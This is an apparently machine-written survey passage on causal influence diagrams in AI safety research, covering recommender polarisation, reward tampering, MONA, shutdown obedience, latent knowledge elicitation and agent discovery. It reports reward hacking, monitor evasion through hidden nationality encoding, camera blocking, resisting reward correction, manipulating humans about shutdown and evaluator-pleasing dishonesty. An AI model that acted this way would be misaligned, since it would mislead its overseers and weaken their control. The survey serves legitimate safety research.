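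In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model builds a causal influence diagram (CID) of its task before it acts, consults it when choosing an action, and revises it as it gets new information. An overseer can check the diagram. But if the model leaves out an arrow, the diagram could fail to show an incentive, and the model might not act on the diagram it drew.

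Whether the analysis finds an incentive can depend on what we count as the agent, even when the physical facts are settled. Carey credits an example to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Q-learning* trains a system to estimate the future reward of each action in each state, and the system then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system and its utility is the reward, the graph has a path from the action through the next state to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action and its utility is the estimate, then utility depends only on the current state and the action. The next state becomes a side effect, and the incentive disappears. Both graphs describe the same machine, so the missing incentive in the second should not reassure us.

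The concepts also describe optimal policies, and a trained system may not have one. The 2020 paper by Carey and Langlois's group describes incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, which assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A weak recommender might never discover that polarising people helps it meet its objective, or might polarise them by accident. More capable systems should fit the assumption better, but Carey's thesis is theoretical and includes no experiments on AI systems to test how well they fit it.

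### More than one decision

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, the second digit makes no difference. The single-decision criteria for response and instrumental control incentives can still rule out incentives if we treat the other decisions as ordinary variables. But they may fail to rule out some incentives that could be excluded, because they don't account for what an optimal agent would do at the other decisions, such as not entering 8 first.

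It is harder to determine which observations are valuable to an agent when it can forget things between decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete criterion for *soluble* diagrams, in which an agent can forget only what is irrelevant to its later choices. The method removes useless observations repeatedly, because removing one can make another useless.

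The criterion does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. For example, suppose D and D' are both decisions in the graph D → D' → U, which also has a direct arrow D → U. Remembering D never helps the agent choose D', because the agent can plan both decisions in advance, but d-separation suggests that it could help.

However, observing a past decision can be valuable if the agent has forgotten something important. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed, writes a note, forgets the coin and then has to call it after reading the note. A correct call earns 1. Reading the note is worth 0.5, because without it the agent can only guess. Earlier criteria could not settle whether a graph like this admits value of information for the note. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that this graph and a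 wide class of similar ones do. They show that one condition in the strongest known criterion is necessary, but leave open whether its other conditions are. This open question matters for AI agents that make long series of decisions with limited memory and leave notes for themselves.

### Is utility an effect like any other?

A causal influence diagram (CID) draws arrows into utility as it would for any other effect. In traditional influence diagrams, these arrows mostly showed which variables were used to calculate utility. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) describes a value node as representing the expected utility of its parents, and if there are several value nodes, the total utility is their sum. In a structural causal influence model (SCIM), by contrast, utility has its own equation, and we can intervene on it.

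That is reasonable for clicks, which a server records. It is less reasonable if utility means how good an outcome is. A utility defined as a function of other variables can't change while those variables stay the same, as with the agents whose objectives favoured more or fewer bicycles.

Whether utility is a variable in the graph or just a function of the outcome affects which incentives a diagram can show. Everitt and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced system might manipulate its own objective function to obtain reward, and interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective function. A diagram can show this incentive only if it has a node for the mechanism that computes the reward and a path to that node from the decision. If utility is just a function of the outcome, the diagram contains no such mechanism for the system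 to tamper with. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses causal influence diagrams (CIDs) to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows, also keeps utilities as variables in the graph.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, offers a principle for connecting utility to causal structure. It mirrors the causal Markov assumption, with effects in the place of causes, since a cause is often valuable because of its effects. Define the value that x adds to y as

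u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

The condition then states that once we take a variable's children into account, the value that variable adds does not depend on any other variable that is not its ancestor. For example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for that reaction. The risk factor matters to whether giving the drug is worthwhile only until we know whether the symptoms eased and whether the patient had a reaction. The condition applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of its variables. If the adverse reaction were missing, the risk factor would seem to matter and the graph would not show why.

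Vassend's method starts with a causal graph that has no value nodes. The modeller then adds a value node for each variable that has value of its own, draws arrows to it from that variable and that variable's children, and sums the value nodes. If a platform's owners care about both clicks and whether users become polarised, clicks and polarisation each get a value node. This is a more disciplined way to diagram what people want than adding arrows by intuition.

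The condition less clearly applies to training objectives. Vassend proposes it as a standard for rational preferences, but a training objective is whatever someone programmed. Suppose a recommender's score counts each click double when it is raining at head office. Clicks and rain have no shared effect outside the scoring program, so the condition implies that rain should not change what a click is worth, and this objective violates it. But if we count the score itself as an event, the graph must include it as a shared effect of clicks and rain, and the violation disappears. We therefore can't use the condition to decide whether to treat a score as an event, because we have to decide that before we can apply it.

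## Can a system be redesigned so that an unwanted incentive disappears?

A recommender that maximises clicks can have an incentive to polarise its users because a path in its causal diagram runs from its decision through their opinions to its utility. Designers can remove some of the arrows because they choose what the system is rewarded for, though they can't change how people react to posts. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that different training methods can give different diagrams, so the diagrams are useful for comparing designs.

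### Rewarding predicted clicks

The original diagram has the arrows post → opinion → clicks and post → clicks. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt's group proposed learning a model of each user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts. The diagram becomes

original opinion → predicted clicks ← post → later opinion,

with predicted clicks as the utility. Posts still affect later opinions, but no arrow leads from there to the utility, so the instrumental control incentive is gone.

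Suppose no user is polarised at first. In the earlier example, unpolarised users give political posts 0.4 expected clicks and apolitical posts 0.5. The frozen model predicts these figures, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. Under the old reward, political posts scored higher, with 0.75 against 0.51 for apolitical posts.

This works only if the predictions describe users whose opinions the posts have not yet changed. If an engineer fits the model to past clicks without recording opinions, it will learn click rates of 0.75 and 0.51, which include the effect of polarisation. The recommender then polarises as many people as before, even though the diagram still has no path through later opinion. Retraining causes a different problem. If the engineer regularly updates the model with new clicks, and the recommender maximises its reward over many rounds, today's post can affect tomorrow's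 reward by changing opinions and, through the resulting clicks, the model.

### Cutting the path through opinion

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this design. They call a variable *delicate* if its proper value is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. A *path-specific objective* gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variable. The designer chooses a default action and scores every option as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under that default.

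The diagram used for scoring has no arrow from post to opinion, although posts still affect opinions in the world. The default is apolitical posts, so 10% of users count as polarised whatever the recommender does. Political posts score 0.45, as we calculated earlier, against 0.51 for apolitical posts, so the agent now prefers apolitical posts.

The recommendation depends on the choice of default. If the default were political posts, the scoring model would count 70% of users as polarised, and the scores would be 0.75 for political posts and 0.57 for apolitical ones. The recommender would therefore show political posts again, although it would still have no incentive to influence opinion, because opinion in the scoring model would not depend on its decision. Farquhar and colleagues suggest taking the default from a policy that the designer trusts. If nobody can simulate such a policy, the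 designer can use a rule for how opinions normally change, or hold opinions at their current values, which is the frozen-model design.

When an agent acts repeatedly, even perfect experiments can't generally identify the objective. Suppose today's post makes a user more loyal to the platform, and loyalty affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. Calculating the objective then requires the user's new loyalty for the effect on clicks and her default loyalty for the effect on opinions, and no real user has both. A simulator can calculate it because it can run the same user twice with the same random numbers.

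### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Clicking made users more loyal, and so more likely to return, and seeing a topic made them more interested in it. Neural networks learned to recommend articles over 2,000 steps, and every ten steps the simulation replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. The path-specific objective changed only the scores used to pick the best networks.

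Across 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy was about the same and computing time rose by less than 15%. Loyalty, which the experimenters had not treated as delicate, changed as much as before. Preferences still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, which in this simulation strengthens those tastes, whether or not the recommender gains from it.

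The method therefore needs the delicate variable to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but their simulation shows what happens if those preferences are unstable.

Another example shows that an agent may exploit its own accidents. The agent wants to reach an ice cream, and a person standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as delicate, and holds it at its current value, takes the long path. But if this agent makes random moves 10% of the time and happens to knock the person in, it then takes the short path, because its score takes the person's new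 position as given.

An *impact incentive*, which Carey defines to include side effects, can remain after these redesigns. Suppose political posts get 0.6 clicks and apolitical posts 0.5, whether or not users are polarised. Opinion then has no effect on utility, so a path-specific objective doesn't change which posts the recommender shows. It shows political posts, and 70% of its users become polarised, compared with 10% if it had shown apolitical posts. Relative to a baseline of apolitical posts, there is an impact incentive on opinion for any threshold below 60 percentage points.

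A designer could instead penalise changes in opinion, but this adds an arrow from opinion to utility. If the penalty compares users' current opinions with their original ones, the recommender has an incentive to stop users from changing their minds on their own.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that maximise its total reward over time. A program usually computes that reward, and a capable agent might find a way to alter the program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected when the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on two squares that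 switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

The original diagram contains the path

action → next reward function → reward,

and an optimal agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The proposed remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by the reward function it has now. Later reward functions then have no arrow into the rewards that the agent is currently maximising, so it gains nothing by making them more generous.

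However, a longer path can remain:

action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward.

Suppose two rocks and one diamond are within reach, and the current function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. By that function, avoiding the user is worth 2, because the agent will then collect both rocks, while meeting the user is worth −1, because its future self will then collect the diamond. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and preserves the mistaken function.

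Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores the effect of a changed reward function on its own later behaviour. It plans as if it would collect the rocks whether or not the user corrects its reward function, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the user. In their grid, this agent walks past the user, gets the correction and gathers diamonds. The same indifference gives it no reason to protect a correct reward function from accidental damage. Which agent is better depends on whether accidents or refused corrections are the greater worry.

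Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the agent is rewarded for states of the world, not for the function itself. The first assumption fails if other agents can read the function, because an agent might then rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Designers could also have the agent pursue the reward function it would have had if it had followed some safe policy from the start. This is a path-specific objective with the reward function as the delicate variable. The objective removes the agent's reason to resist correction but leaves it an incentive to find out what the function would have been. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might interrogate its user forcefully to learn more.

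### Rewarding one step at a time

Even if the reward function is protected, an agent can still tamper with its inputs, for example by blocking the camera that supplies them. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses a wider class of such problems, in which an agent gets a high reward through a multi-step plan that its designers would not want.

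Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. Its causal diagram has paths from the action through every later state to later rewards, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on those states. MONA credits an action only with the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards are therefore no longer utility nodes for that action. The diagram still admits an incentive to control the immediate state and the overseer's estimate, for instance by misleading the overseer, but it admits no incentive to control later states.

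The experiments gave both methods the same rewards. In two of them, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

- **Writing tests, then code.** The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary method produced a model that wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate tests that it had not written.
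- **Loan applications.** The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary method exceeded this without alerting the monitor, by making summaries more negative for one nationality. MONA scored about 0.4.
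- **Blocking a camera.** On a small grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent did not.

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also changed only the stated nationality. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't, which is good evidence that nationality affected only the ordinary model's decisions. It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded it indirectly. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training.

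The diagram also suggests how MONA could fail. If approval depends on what happens after the action, the path through later states returns. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this by letting a frozen model make the loan decision and basing approval of the summary on the result, the hidden use of nationality came back.

MONA can't prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Agents trained with it can also miss good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. An experiment with bidding agents was inconclusive, because agents given ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

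### Obeying a request to shut down

A system that earns reward by operating has a reason to avoid being switched off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, represent the problem as

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

Other arrows are possible, including some that bypass the request. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system shuts down, and U be the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They state three conditions:

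- **Obedience:** P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, her expected utility is lower if the system carries on than if it shuts down.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would not leave the human worse off than the neutral level, on average.

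Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0 (E[U] ≥ 0). Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient system complies. In all other cases carrying on is at least as good as shutdown, so the human does at least as well overall as if the system always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down would give her an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, a system could make itself indispensable. For example, if carrying on gives the human a utility of −1 and shutdown would give her −10, she can be perfectly vigilant and never ask for shutdown.

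Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 from continuing a conversation and the other half lose 4, while stopping is worth 0. If everyone in the second group asks the chatbot to stop and it obeys, the average value per user is 0.5. If it flatters its users and half of the second group never ask, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.5. The chatbot has still obeyed every request and is safe to switch off, but vigilance has failed because some users who lose by continuing never ask it to stop.

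A system with no incentive to influence a shutdown request may still influence it, just as the recommender influenced its users' tastes. Two earlier designs can fail in this way. *Utility indifference* compensates the system for a shutdown request so that it has no reason to prevent one. *Causal indifference*, an example of a path-specific objective, scores the system's behaviour under do(H=1) and do(H=0), where H is the human's request. This cuts the arrow from the system's first decision to the request. In Carey and Everitt's example, manipulating the human raises the system's reward even with the request held fixed. Under both designs, the system therefore manipulates her and then obeys, and her expected utility is −1/4.

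A system that knew what the human needed could also shut down at the right times without being obedient. It might manipulate her into requesting the opposite of what is good for her, recognise that her requests were reversed, and do the opposite of what she says. But it would fail her if her values changed and she simply wanted it to obey her. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are necessary and sufficient for a policy to remain at least as good as shutdown under every change in her values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

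They propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions, but vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility. They acknowledge that someone who could write down this utility could have the system maximise it directly. The conditions are more useful as a standard for judging other methods than as a way to build a system.

### Training a system to report what it knows

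Choosing the right objective doesn't ensure that training produces a system that pursues it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, proves a result of this kind for systems trained to answer questions. An answer is *honest* if it is the one that the system considers most likely to be true. The developers can't observe this belief, so an evaluator rewards the answers that it judges to be correct:

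truth → evaluator's judgement → reward ← answer.

For some questions the evaluator can't see the truth, so the first arrow is missing. For example, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss a subtle bug in a harder one.

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal for the training reward gives the answers the evaluator would accept, even when it believes otherwise.
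2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a system instead of an honest one.

The second proof is like the proofs that an effect is unidentifiable. It compares a system that aims at the truth with one that aims at the evaluator's approval. Both give the same answers throughout training, so feedback on those answers can't distinguish them, but they give different answers about the program with the subtle bug.

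Both theorems assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The first also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, and that the best answer depends on how the world varies. The second applies to any training method that is *indifferent* between systems that do equally well in training. It shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not how likely one is.

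A method that uses something besides answers could therefore fall outside the second theorem, for example by rewarding what researchers find inside the network or by starting from a system that learns honesty more readily. An evaluator that is right in every situation, including those outside training, could also fall outside it. The theorem doesn't show that any such method works. MONA has a similar limit, because it removes a reward for harmful plans but can't guarantee that the model has no other reason to pursue them.

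### Use in practice

Carey hoped that incentive concepts could serve as specifications for future agent designs. The evidence so far comes mostly from small examples. The shutdown conditions are supported by proofs and invented cases, the work on reward tampering by a grid of rocks and diamonds, and path-specific objectives by simulated users. MONA's developers used it to train language models, though on two-step tasks, and did not recommend it for the products of the time. The method in which a language model draws an influence diagram before acting uses the diagram while the system is running and does not redesign its training.

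Some of these designs are much easier to apply than others. An engineer can implement MONA by changing which rewards the training program adds up, because the arrows MONA removes are part of that program. A path-specific objective for a real recommender would need a model of how posts change people's opinions, a way to measure those opinions, and an estimate of what the opinions would have been under the default. Someone would also have to decide which opinions the platform should not try to influence.

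## How can one tell which parts of a system are agents, and what they aim at?

In a causal influence diagram (CID), the modeller usually decides by judgement which variables to mark as an agent's decisions and which as its utilities. This judgement matters, because in Christiano's Q-learning example an incentive disappeared when the modeller counted only part of the system as the agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test instead. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

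A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes the test, because it would charge a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Giving each mechanism its own node

An ordinary causal graph can't show a policy adapting, because it has no node for the policy. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a node M_V for every variable V, with an arrow from M_V to V. This node represents V's mechanism, the rule that sets V given its parents. A decision's mechanism is its policy, and any other variable's mechanism is an equation or a table of probabilities. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second adapts to the first.

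The graph allows two kinds of intervention. An intervention on V changes its value on one occasion, after the system has finished learning. An intervention on M_V changes the rule for V throughout learning, so the system can adapt. If a mouse learns a maze over many attempts, moving the cheese once without warning is the first kind of intervention, and moving it permanently is the second.

### A worked example with two variables

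Suppose a platform can show each user either a post (X=1) or an alternative (X=0), and Y is 1 if the user clicks. The post gets clicks from 50% of users and the alternative from 40%, and the platform always shows the post. We follow the procedure of Kenton and colleagues to find out whether there is an agent here and what it aims at.

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of nodes, hold the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. Changing what users see changes the click rate, so there is an arrow X → Y. Now suppose that users' tastes change, so that the post gets clicks from only 30%, and the platform has time to learn. If it switches to the alternative, there is an arrow M_Y → M_X. Replacing the platform's policy doesn't change how users react to either post, so there is no arrow from M_X to M_Y.
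2. **Check whether Y matters for its own sake.** Cut Y off from everything it affects, and see whether the policy still responds to changes in M_Y. Here Y affects nothing else, so the policy still responds.
3. **Check whether the policy responds because of what X does.** Make clicks independent of the post, at 40% whatever the user sees, and then raise the rate to 50% whatever the user sees. The policy stays the same, so its earlier response depended on X's effect on Y.
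4. **Label the variables.** An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is *terminal*. The terminal arrow here runs from M_Y to M_X, which makes X a decision and Y a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

If the platform followed a fixed rule, M_X would not respond to anything. The graph would then have no terminal arrows, and the procedure would find no agent.

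The second step separates goals from means. In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, a mouse that had learned this would choose left, so its policy responds to the mechanism for its position. But if finding cheese no longer depended on position, its policy would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position is only a means and the cheese is the goal.

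Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents choose optimally after every intervention on a mechanism. Agents must also break ties consistently, or a policy might change for no reason in step 3. Another assumption rules out agents that share a utility, such as a robot and a human who both aim to satisfy the human's preferences. The procedure labels such a pair as one agent.

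### What the test counts as an agent

A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it no longer changes after training.

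This verdict is less clear for a language model. If a user tells a deployed model that a tool now does the opposite of what it did before, the model may use the tool differently even though its weights haven't changed. If the message counts as an observation, the policy hasn't changed, because it already specified how to respond to such a message. If the message counts as part of the change to the tool's mechanism, the model has adapted. Carey, commenting on Kenton's 2022 forum post about *Discovering Agents*, remarked that the idea works well when the variables are already neatly divided into object-level and mechanism nodes. For systems that learn from their context, making that division is a large part of the problem.

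The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Take a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct:

blueprint → thermometer → correct reading

If we include the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness as variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, but none is the only right one. A 2024 reprint of the paper's abstract adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

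Mechanised graphs also reveal a gap in incentive analysis. The diagram for the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks had no path through later opinion, but the recommender could still polarise users if an engineer had fitted the predictions to past clicks. The mechanised graph does show a path, which runs from the mechanism for later opinion through the mechanism for predicted clicks to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

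### Several agents

When several agents interact, each one's best policy can depend on the others' policies, so the arrows between mechanisms may form loops. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents such systems as *causal games*, influence diagrams where each decision and utility belongs to a particular agent.

In their example, a worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker went to university, but not whether the worker is lazy, and decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

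To complete the model, one has to say how the agents choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues use a *rationality relation*, which lists the policies an agent might choose given all the other mechanisms. If each agent chooses a best response to the other, the result is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The job market has three kinds of equilibrium:

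| What workers do | What the firm does | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to university | Hires everyone without a degree | 5 |
| Half of hard workers go, and no lazy ones | Hires all graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everyone goes | Hires all graduates and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

A causal question about the game can therefore have several answers, one for each equilibrium. An analyst can report all the answers, give only the highest and lowest, or check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium.

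The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. Suppose everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. A government then introduces a lottery that sends a random half of workers to university.

- **After the policies are chosen.** The firm doesn't know about the lottery and still hires only graduates. Half the workers get the job and pay an average of 1.5 for their degrees, and the other half get nothing. The average utility is 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75.
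- **Before the policies are chosen.** The firm knows that a degree no longer says anything about a worker. Hiring gives it 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting gives it −0.5, so it hires everyone. The average utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

In the mechanised graph, the secret lottery is an intervention on the worker's decision, while the announced lottery is an intervention on the mechanism for that decision, which the firm's policy can respond to. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers the cases in between, where each agent knows about only some of the interventions.

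These models barely represent how agents form memories or cope with limited attention. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes *structural causal decision processes*, which repeat a decision problem over time. Their variables can include how memories form, so they need not assume that the agent's beliefs are rational. They can also restrict the available choices, for example by stopping a consumer from spending more than she has. So far they cover only one agent.

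### Intention and deception

Causal games can also be used to define intention and deception without looking inside an agent's mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention, which checks whether a rejected option would have been at least as good if it had produced the same effect. In the equilibrium where everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, a lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 from going and 0 from staying at home. If staying at home also guaranteed the job, it would be worth 5, which is more than 3, so by this test the worker goes to university in order to get the job.

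In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They infer beliefs from behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false.

A behavioural definition of belief can be applied to AI systems, whose beliefs nobody can observe directly, but it can misdescribe a gamble. In the hiring example, the firm hires a lazy worker. It would have done the same if it had observed that the worker was hard-working, and would have rejected the worker if it had observed the truth. By the behavioural definition, the firm falsely believes that the worker is hard-working, and the worker has deceived it. Yet the firm may know that half of all graduates are lazy, and hire them because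 the odds are good.

### Two parts that don't seek reward

An *actor-critic* learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. In a one-step version, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the actual reward. Neither part has reward as its utility, but the whole system seems to pursue reward.

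Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents. The critic adapts when actions start to have different effects on the state of the world. The actor responds only to the critic's estimates, so if we hold those fixed, it doesn't adapt to such changes. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the usual criterion finds no incentive to influence the state, which is plainly wrong for the system as a whole. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser diagram with one agent that maximises reward,

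action → state → reward,

but did not show why it was legitimate.

Jørgensen and colleagues treat utilities as functions of the variables in a graph. To justify using a coarse model in place of a detailed one, they extend causal abstraction to mechanised models, requiring the two models to agree after interventions on mechanisms.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two states, good and bad. The good state follows action A with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7. A reward follows the good state with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1.

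- The critic's best estimate for A is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.
- Its best estimate for B is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The actor chooses B, as a single reward-maximising agent would. Swapping the two states' rewards changes the estimates to 0.74 and 0.34, and both the actor and the single agent switch to A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that their choices match for all such probabilities. The single-agent diagram is therefore a sound description, and it admits an instrumental control incentive on the state.

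The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are as accurate as possible. If a badly trained critic overestimated A, the actor would choose A and the system would not maximise reward. The coarse model also can't represent interventions on the critic, so it can't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the estimates.

### When do many agents make one?

Two agents that share a goal don't necessarily form a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. If two agents each respond to the other, both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair forms a collective agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice, but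 not if each just plays a best response.

They also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. If none of the mechanisms behind a coarse variable respond to anything, and the abstraction loses no information about that variable's parents, then the coarse variable can't adapt either. They suggest that results like this could one day help show that AI systems meant to check one another, for example by debating, are not secretly working towards a common goal.

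To test the idea on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but total world pollution harms them. The researchers reduced some citizens' preference for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium among all the citizens. They then examined whether a simpler model, with each country as one agent, could predict the result. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to map changes in citizens' preferences to changes in national ones, and tested the predictions on 500 more.

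The three voting systems were a *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, a median vote, and a "random dictator". The VCG mechanism uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and picks the level that maximises citizens' total utility. Under the random dictator system, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention.

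| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a national utility of the form the model assumes. The median vote result is more informative, because no such algebra guaranteed that the model would work. With a random dictator, the outcome depends on who is in charge, and treating the country as one agent was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. These results come from a simulation with simple preferences, which Jørgensen and colleagues present as a proof of concept.

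### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

In Jørgensen and colleagues' framework, every variable is an agent with respect to some utility, because every policy is a best response to a constant utility. They reply that assuming a constant utility leads to no false predictions, but to no substantial ones either. They also define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. This excludes a rock, but it doesn't identify an agent's goal, because even an adaptive variable's policy is a best response to a constant utility.

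A better reply is to score each candidate goal by how well it predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a given utility function, they consider the policies that are as random as possible for the level of expected utility they achieve. With a single decision, such a policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to

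e^(β × expected utility of the option).

When β is 0, the choice is completely random, and as β grows, the best option becomes more and more likely. Write π_β for this policy and π for the policy we want to score. Then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | observations) − log(1/n_D) ) ],

where n_D is the number of options at decision D. The formula measures how much better the best-fitting π_β predicts the agent's choices than random guessing does.

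For the mouse on the ice, going right has an expected utility of 0.70 and going left 0.30. With logarithms to base 2:

- A mouse that goes right half the time scores 0.
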